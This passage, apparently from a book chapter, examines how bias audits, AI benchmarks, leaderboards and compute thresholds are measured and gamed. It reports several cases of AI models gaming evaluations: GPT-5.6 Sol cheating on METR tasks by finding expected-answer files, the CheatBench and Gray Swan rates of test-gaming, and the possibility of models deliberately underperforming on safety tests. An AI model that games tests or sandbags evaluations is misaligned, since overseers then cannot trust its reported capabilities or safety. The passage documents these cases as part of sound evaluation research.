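New York City went further with hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, bars employers from using certain programs to score or select job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the program for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

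The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each racial group, each sex and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a program selects 30 per cent of the women who apply and 50 per cent of the men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York City's law sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that employers need not act on a bad result.

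The impact ratio differs from the standard each side used in the COMPAS dispute. It compares how often a program selects people from each group and doesn't measure whether it selects the right people. The program in the earlier example flagged 50 per cent of Group A and 30 per cent of Group B, so its ratio was also 0.6, although its precision was the same for both groups. A useless program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.

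For programs that produce scores, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. An auditor following the law could report a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 5 per cent of the women and 15 per cent of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.33.

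### When a missing audit proves nothing

For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires employers to give applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

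The researchers could not conclude from the missing audits that employers were widely breaking the law. The law covers a program only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters give more weight to interviews therefore does not need an audit, even if another employer using the same program does. Outsiders cannot see how recruiters weigh a score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long statement that the law did not cover its program. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that has nothing to report.

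New York City specified the calculation in detail but let employers decide whether to do it. An employer could avoid it by describing its hiring process differently, whereas the Army Corps of Engineers had to alter a figure to get its longer locks past a cost-benefit test.

Employers also had a good reason to keep a bad result private. The largest penalty for a single violation was $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but rejected applicants could use a published ratio of 0.6 to help them sue for much more. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors said in the same interviews that many programs on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Employers were probably choosing to publish the good results, though Wright and colleagues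 could not prove this.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later found 116 audits, 53 per cent of which had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the earlier study's reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2 per cent of ratios are low, nearly half of all reports that long will include one by chance. How common low ratios appear therefore depends on whether a writer counts ratios or audits.

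Missing data made the ratios even less certain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditors left out applicants who had not given their race or sex. Suppose a program selects half of the white applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, for a ratio of 0.9. If another 20 Black applicants did not state their race and the program rejected them all, the true ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, which they accepted was unlikely. If the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the others, 28 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

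Auditors even disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison in an impact ratio. The ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it can't exceed 1, yet 54 per cent of the audits included a ratio above 1. The law also let auditors pool data from several employers, or use invented test data when real data were scarce. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, which would make almost any program look fair.

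### The Comptroller's audit and after

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's checks. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's account, reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

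The city had relied on complaints and received only two in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent three of them to the right place. Better telephone staff would not have solved the main problem, which is that applicants rarely know that a program rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score.

The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI conducts these bias audits, so it gains if more employers think they need one.) In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* told the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from the department, which had more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine.

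Other governments have prohibited discriminatory results instead of only requiring a number. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to confirm that a practice can be illegal because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. By contrast, President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority.

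The state amendment makes the impact ratio more useful to a rejected applicant, who now has a clear basis in state law for suing over a low ratio. For the same reason, it gives employers another motive to decide that Local Law 144 does not cover their software. Readers will not learn much about hiring in New York from the published ratios until stricter enforcement by the city outweighs that motive.

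## Public leaderboards and self-reported scores, 2006 to 2026

New York had to order employers to publish impact ratios, and many found reasons not to. AI companies publish test scores without being ordered to, usually on the day they release a product. DARPA introduced scored tests in the 1980s partly to satisfy people who doubted that speech research was worth funding. Twenty years later, companies and universities were running similar contests for their own reasons, often with no sceptical funder to satisfy.

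### A million dollars for better predictions

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own program. It released about 100 million ratings of one to five stars, which some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. Contestants used these to predict another 2.8 million ratings that Netflix withheld.

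The metric was the root mean squared error. If a program predicts 3, 4 and 5 stars for films that a customer rates 4, 4 and 3, it is wrong by 1, 0 and 2 stars. The squares of these errors average 1.67, and the square root of that is 1.29. Netflix's own program had an error of 0.9525, and the winner had to reach about 0.857, which is 10 percent lower.

Netflix secretly divided the hidden ratings into halves. Contestants could submit predictions once a day. Netflix scored them on one half and displayed the results on a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score. Only the other half counted towards the prize. When the contest closed in July 2009, a team called The Ensemble led the leaderboard by 0.8553 to 0.8554 (lower scores were better). On the half that counted, it tied at 0.8567 with BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which won because it had submitted twenty minutes earlier.

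Netflix adopted this test to get better predictions. The hidden ratings let it pay strangers for them without first judging their qualifications. That resembles Porter's "societies of strangers", but nobody with power over Netflix had demanded the test, and its experts weren't defending themselves against anyone.

### ImageNet and its hidden labels

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues assembled ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 it was the basis of a yearly competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best team. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits this result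 with starting the "deep learning revolution".

Most computer-vision researchers had thought little of neural networks, so the Toronto team was a distrusted group that gained from a fixed test. Sceptics didn't have to respect the team's theory to see that its program made far fewer mistakes. However, the team had not designed the test, and the people who designed it were not under attack.

The organisers kept the labels of the test photographs secret and allowed each team two submissions a week. In 2015 they banned a team from the Chinese company Baidu for a year after finding that it had used several accounts to submit about 200 times in six months. Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58 per cent, against Google's 4.82. Repeated submissions help even if nobody sees the labels. Suppose a team has 200 equally good programs, each with a true error rate near 4.6 per cent. If their errors on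 100,000 photographs were independent, the luckiest program's measured error rate would probably be about 0.18 points below its true rate, which is most of Baidu's lead. Versions of one program tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain was probably smaller.

The competition ended in 2017, but ImageNet remained in use. Researchers generally reported results on a separate set of 50,000 photographs whose labels anyone could download.

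### Developers mark their own work

With language models, it became normal for developers to score their own systems. In 2020 researchers published both the questions and the answers for MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. A developer could test its own model and announce the score without involving anyone else.

Unlike the teams that NIST had scored for DARPA, a company that scores its own model can choose which benchmarks to report, how to run them and whether to disclose its method. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared the model's 90.0 per cent on MMLU with 86.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google's technical report shows that the two scores came from different testing methods.

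| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, after five example questions | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Best answer from 32 attempts with written reasoning | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 scored higher with the first method and Gemini with the second. Google's announcement compared Gemini's score from the second method with GPT-4's from the first, which raised Gemini's lead from 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points.

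Publishing test questions can also lead to contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. Suppose Model A can answer 60 per cent of new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 20 + 0.6 × 80, or 68 per cent, and beat Model B, which can answer 65 per cent and has memorised nothing. Developers can cause contamination by accident, since they train models on text from much of the internet. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the strongest models did about as well on both sets.

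Investors and customers now follow these scores too. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt remarked that technology executives recite their MMLU results to shareholders. He wrote soon after a little-known competitor's strong results on reasoning tests had shaken stock markets worldwide. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), companies choose which coding tools to buy based on the same numbers that developers use to advertise them.

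People comparing AI models often have little to go on besides published scores. In September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within about a week. Marie (2026) observed in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that someone who read only the published scores might conclude that Meta's model was the best at coding and Anthropic's was far behind. He doubted that conclusion because the companies had said very little about the prompts, tools and settings behind their figures.

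### Hardt's case for rankings

Hardt accepts nearly all the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that researchers exploit quirks in the data. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians would have kept the test set hidden, but researchers put it online and used it thousands of times, and the field still made progress. His explanation is that rankings often replicate even though exact scores don't.

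The best direct evidence comes from a 2019 study by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every program did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the programs ranked in almost the same order, and one that was a point better on the old test was usually at least a point better on the new one. If researchers had merely been tailoring their programs to the old photographs, the later programs should have lost their advantage on the new ones.

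Hardt adds that programs rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on ImageNet. Researchers also created ImageNot, which matches ImageNet's size but uses noisy web material and otherwise differs as much as possible. They trained the main programs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same.

This is enough for an engineer choosing between two designs, who needs to know which is better, not how many photographs it will get right in a customer's warehouse. But Hardt thinks language models weaken the argument in three ways. First, developers train them on different data, so a worse model may score higher because its training better suited the test. One remedy is to give every model the same extra training on similar questions before testing it. Second, models may become better than the people who write and mark the tests.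 Third, using models as judges introduces new biases, including one in favour of their own answers.

His other worry is about benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a leaderboard uses each model's average rank on three tasks. A beats B on the first two, and B beats A on the third, so A leads. Then two weaker models, C and D, join. Both lose to B on every task, but they beat A on the third. A's average rank worsens from 1.33 to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads even though neither model's performance has changed.

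| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C and D join | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, before C and D join | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, afterwards | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, afterwards | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

B now ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed. Economists who study voting have long known that no way of combining rankings avoids every such problem.

### Better at what?

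A benchmark can produce a stable ranking and still have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that researchers had begun to treat ImageNet as a measure of visual understanding and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as a measure of language understanding. They thought no fixed collection of examples could represent such general abilities. The title refers to a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world and has a door marked "everything else".

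Hardt is partly answering a different question from Raji's group. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate three conclusions someone might draw from an ImageNet score. The first is that a program will do about as well on more photographs of the same sort, which requires only ordinary statistical assumptions. The second is that it will do well on other sets of images, and ImageNot is good evidence for a version of this. The third is that it is better at image classification in general. To support this conclusion, a researcher also has to say what the ability consists of and why ImageNet's 1,000 categories represent it.

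Many builders of language-model tests leave out this last step. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About half claimed to measure something like reasoning or harmlessness without a clear, agreed definition, and only 16 per cent came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Maria Eriksson and her colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reviewed roughly 100 critical studies for *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, and over half dated from 2023 or later. Two of the newer complaints are that developers can deliberately make a model underperform on safety tests, and that scores on some safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety.

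Rankings are least helpful to a reader who needs to know whether a model is good enough. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles an index of AI capabilities, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. The index may well have ranked the models correctly, but it would still have misled an employer deciding whether to replace an analyst.

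### Who paid for the mathematics problems

Some organisations responded to contamination by writing harder questions and hiding the answers. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that could take a specialist hours or days to solve. Six weeks later OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of them, whereas no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent.

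Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until the day of that announcement. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, because Epoch's contract had prevented it from telling them. Epoch admitted that it should have insisted on being open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

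The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, lower than the figure OpenAI had reported. The gap does not prove cheating, since the released model was different, Epoch used a larger set of problems, and OpenAI had said that its own figure came from a setting that used much more computing power. But readers could not tell how much each difference contributed. The AEC faced a similar difficulty when it paid for the reactor study, because a sponsor's involvement makes people doubt a number even when it is right.

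A more basic fault was that 42 per cent of all the test's problems contained errors. Epoch addressed these in a corrected version in June 2026, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Keeping the problems secret had protected the test from contamination, but it also meant that few mathematicians could check the answers. In September OpenAI announced that its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 98 per cent on the corrected version's hardest tier, or 42 of its 43 problems. Astra later solved the last one, so the tier could no longer distinguish between the best models.

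### The tests that rejected correct code

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton introduced in 2023, uses real bugs from public software projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and a program then runs the tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the bug. Some of these tests were unfair because, for example, they might require a function name that wasn't in the bug report. OpenAI therefore paid experienced programmers to check the tasks, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

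By early 2026 the best models were scoring about 80 per cent. OpenAI then examined the 138 tasks that models most often failed and found that at least 82 of them, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A perfect programmer who had never seen the tests would have scored just under 84 per cent if all 82 rejected her solutions, so much of the apparent room for improvement was not real. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. A model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce the function name the test expects, and so pass where a correct solution with a different name would fail.

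OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified that February. Anthropic's models were doing slightly better on it than OpenAI's at the time, so OpenAI stood to gain from dropping it. But its complaint was specific enough for others to check, and Epoch later rated the benchmark as flawed too. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and audited that one too in 2026. Ganhotra wants every coding leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes the results of such checks and a second score based only on the tasks that pass.

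### Twenty-seven tries at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, has no answer key. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The organisers convert the votes into ratings, as in chess. If R is a model's rating:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R of B − R of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64 per cent of the votes between them. Visitors keep asking new questions, so no developer can memorise the test in advance.

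In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few companies could also gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the months before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves a rating by 10 points, the luckiest will appear about 20 points better than it is. New votes after the release would correct some of this inflation, but a company can also use private testing to find the version whose style voters prefer.

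In April 2025, Meta openly entered an experimental Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, and it came second on the Arena. When the version that people could download appeared there, it came 32nd.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with freely available weights had together received 30 per cent. To test whether the data helped, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. The model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent with 70 per cent Arena data. This shows that a developer can train a model specifically for the Arena, although a model that pleases voters more may also please ordinary users more.

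Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the same leaderboard. The Arena's organisers disputed some of the figures and said any developer could test privately. By then they were turning the project into a company, which raised $100 million that May.

### ARC-AGI-3 with and without a memory

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, keeps one set of games "semi-private", meaning it does not publish them but has to send them to a developer's servers to test a model there.

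A language model needs a harness to play a game. This is software that shows the model the screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of the past it can see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) criticised the official harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

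OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra five weeks later, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the developer's features for keeping reasoning and shortening long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
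| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness with its reasoning at maximum. Changing the harness, the software around the model, made more difference than paying for more reasoning. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run.

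Both numbers are valid, and as with COMPAS, the choice between them depends on who is using them. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because every model faces the same conditions, and it thinks a truly general intelligence should not need special help. A customer who will use Astra with those features switched on has more reason to care about the second column.

The trouble came when people compared scores from different columns. OpenAI announced Astra with the 99.9 per cent figure, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had done this too. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still a huge gain in a few months, and Astra ranked above Sol either way.

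ARC Prize now reports both results. It did not present this as a concession to OpenAI and may have had its own reasons, but it expanded its rule soon after OpenAI challenged it in public.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI models, expresses ability as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model works. METR runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve of this form:

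chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which that chance is one half.

Some models pass a task by cheating, for instance by finding the file with the expected answer. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at each of three task lengths.

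| Human time | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 hours | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 32 hours | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The model's time horizon depends on how METR scores the same set of runs, 14 of which involved cheating. Counting the cheating as failure gives success rates of 80, 50 and 20 per cent and a horizon of 8 hours. Counting it as success gives rates of 80, 67 and 50 per cent and a horizon of 32 hours. Discarding the 14 runs gives a horizon of about 12 hours.

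This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR (2026) reported three estimates in June.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

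The upper end of the second interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. The interval is so wide partly because the model had cheated on several of the longest tasks, and discarding those runs left no data for them. The suite also had few long tasks. The Decoder noted that only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

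METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible if the reader wants to know what work the model will finish. It is less suited to estimating what a dangerous model could do, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The rule also requires a good deal of judgment. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs or using methods the task forbids. Software flags suspicious runs, but human reviewers make the final decision. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

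Other choices also change the numbers. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent (METR 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human experts took on the tasks. A plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. Much as Hardt found with ImageNet, the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

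Even a reliable trend needs careful reading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly reposted that chart, and many take it as a sign that models will soon replace office workers. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real research, where success is harder to define.

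METR has partly accepted this criticism. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one, which no program could have marked, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. METR had run out of important things that a computer could check, so it had moved from a mechanical score towards the agreement of specialists, which Porter calls disciplinary objectivity.

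### Competition or distrust

Competition now seems the better explanation of why companies publish scores. They publish without being forced and show none of the reluctance of the accountants Porter describes, because a score that beats a rival's is good advertising. Engineers also need tests to find out whether a change has improved a model, as IBM's engineers did in the 1970s.

Distrust explains more about who runs the tests. If buyers and journalists believed developers' own figures, ARC Prize would have little reason to keep its games hidden, and Epoch would not have needed to test o3 again. An evaluator's independence has become a selling point. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI security, publishes a table of how often models game their tests. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a December 2026 TechCrunch report, the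 company says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions.

Such tables also show how quickly distrust of scores leads to more scores. In October 2026 the non-profit Center for AI Safety introduced CheatBench to measure how often models cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and at least 39 per cent for every other model. In Gray Swan's December table, Opus 5.5 gamed the test 4.1 per cent of the time and ranked behind four OpenAI models, the best of which had a rate of 0.8 per cent. Both results could be right, because some of the models were newer and the situations were different. But they would lead a customer who wants an honest model to different choices, and Hardt's point about stable rankings would not help her much.

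The two explanations overlap, because Porter counts rivals and customers among the outsiders who can force experts to accept a rule. Rivals have made some of the sharpest criticisms, including those of the Arena by Cohere's researchers. But these outsiders lack DARPA's control over funding, which meant that a speech laboratory could lose its grant if it refused Wayne's tests. A company that dislikes a benchmark can report a different one in its announcement.

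## Numerical thresholds in AI law and company safety policies, 2023 to 2026

A law that puts extra duties on dangerous AI models has to define which models it covers. In 2023 officials had no reliable way to measure how dangerous a model was, and its developer had an obvious interest in the result. Lawmakers therefore chose to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train a model. Around the same time, leading companies published safety policies with their own thresholds. These thresholds were based on dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the policies set out what the company would do if a model had them.

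### Why lawmakers counted operations

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

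California went back to a threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes any later fine-tuning (further training) of the same model. According to National Law Review, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

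The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold of 10^23 operations to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission used training compute because it wanted conditions that were simple to check and thought it could not feasibly list every ability such a model must have. It called compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present.

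For many language models, a developer can estimate the number with one line of arithmetic:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The table applies the formula to the sizes of two of Meta's Llama 3 models.

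| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The Austrian regulator RTR has the same figure for the larger model, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

A second method calculates the number of operations from the hardware used. If 16,000 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second, run for 70 days at 40 per cent of that speed, they perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, as many as the larger model needed. An official who doubts a developer's figure could therefore check it by asking the owner of the data centre how many chips the developer used and for how long. As Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the developer would not have to reveal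 how its model works.

Someone still has to decide which computation to count. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 training examples with a model and trains on the best ten should count the computation for all 100. But a developer that uses a large model to teach a smaller one (distillation) need not count the computation that trained the large one. The Commission also accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25, and stay under the 10^25 threshold.

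The European rule gives officials considerable discretion. A developer above the 10^25 threshold can argue, with evidence, that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act. California's legislators gave officials less discretion. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers SB 53 covers and instead required a yearly report with recommendations. This makes California's threshold harder to change.

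### A crude proxy or a first filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 instead of some other number. She also collected examples of small models beating much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily outperforming Falcon 180B (180 billion).

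That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. Training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations by the formula above, and training Llama on 15 trillion took about 7 × 10^23. The better model therefore had a twenty-second of the parameters but used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold difference could still put the worse model above a threshold and the better one below it.

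Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Training compute predicts how well a model fits its data, which predicts what it can do, which predicts the risk, but each link is imperfect. They think Hooker misunderstands the purpose of a compute threshold. They want regulators to use it only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and to choose safeguards by testing what those models can do. A filter has to be easy to apply and available early. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, but can't test a model before it exists. At the prices they assumed, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so the filter also leaves out most universities and small firms.

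This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, since their developers have to do little more than some paperwork and testing, but a weaker answer to the complaint that it misses dangerous ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation can produce a comparable model with much less computation, perhaps below the threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model can also become more capable by doing more computation while answering. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness when it reasoned for longer, although its training had not changed. A law could count this computation too, but then whether a model was regulated would depend on how a customer used it.

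The threshold will also cover more models each year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. It isn't clear whether a regulator should respond by raising or lowering the threshold. Better training methods make models trained with the same amount of computation more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. But if most of the 165 turn out to be harmless, the regulator should raise it. Hooker suggested a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, based on an index of several measures. A developer might then not know whether the law covered its model until its competitors had released theirs.

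European regulators have mostly agreed with Heim and Koessler. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that officials should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, proposed regular reviews of the figure in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Another study in the same collection proposed combining benchmark scores into one measure of capability, and a third, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, suggested counting a model's users. Benchmarks are closer than training compute to what regulators care about, but a developer that wants to avoid regulation could make its model underperform on them. It is harder to reduce training compute without making the model worse.

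The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments delayed other parts of the Act but not the rules for these models.

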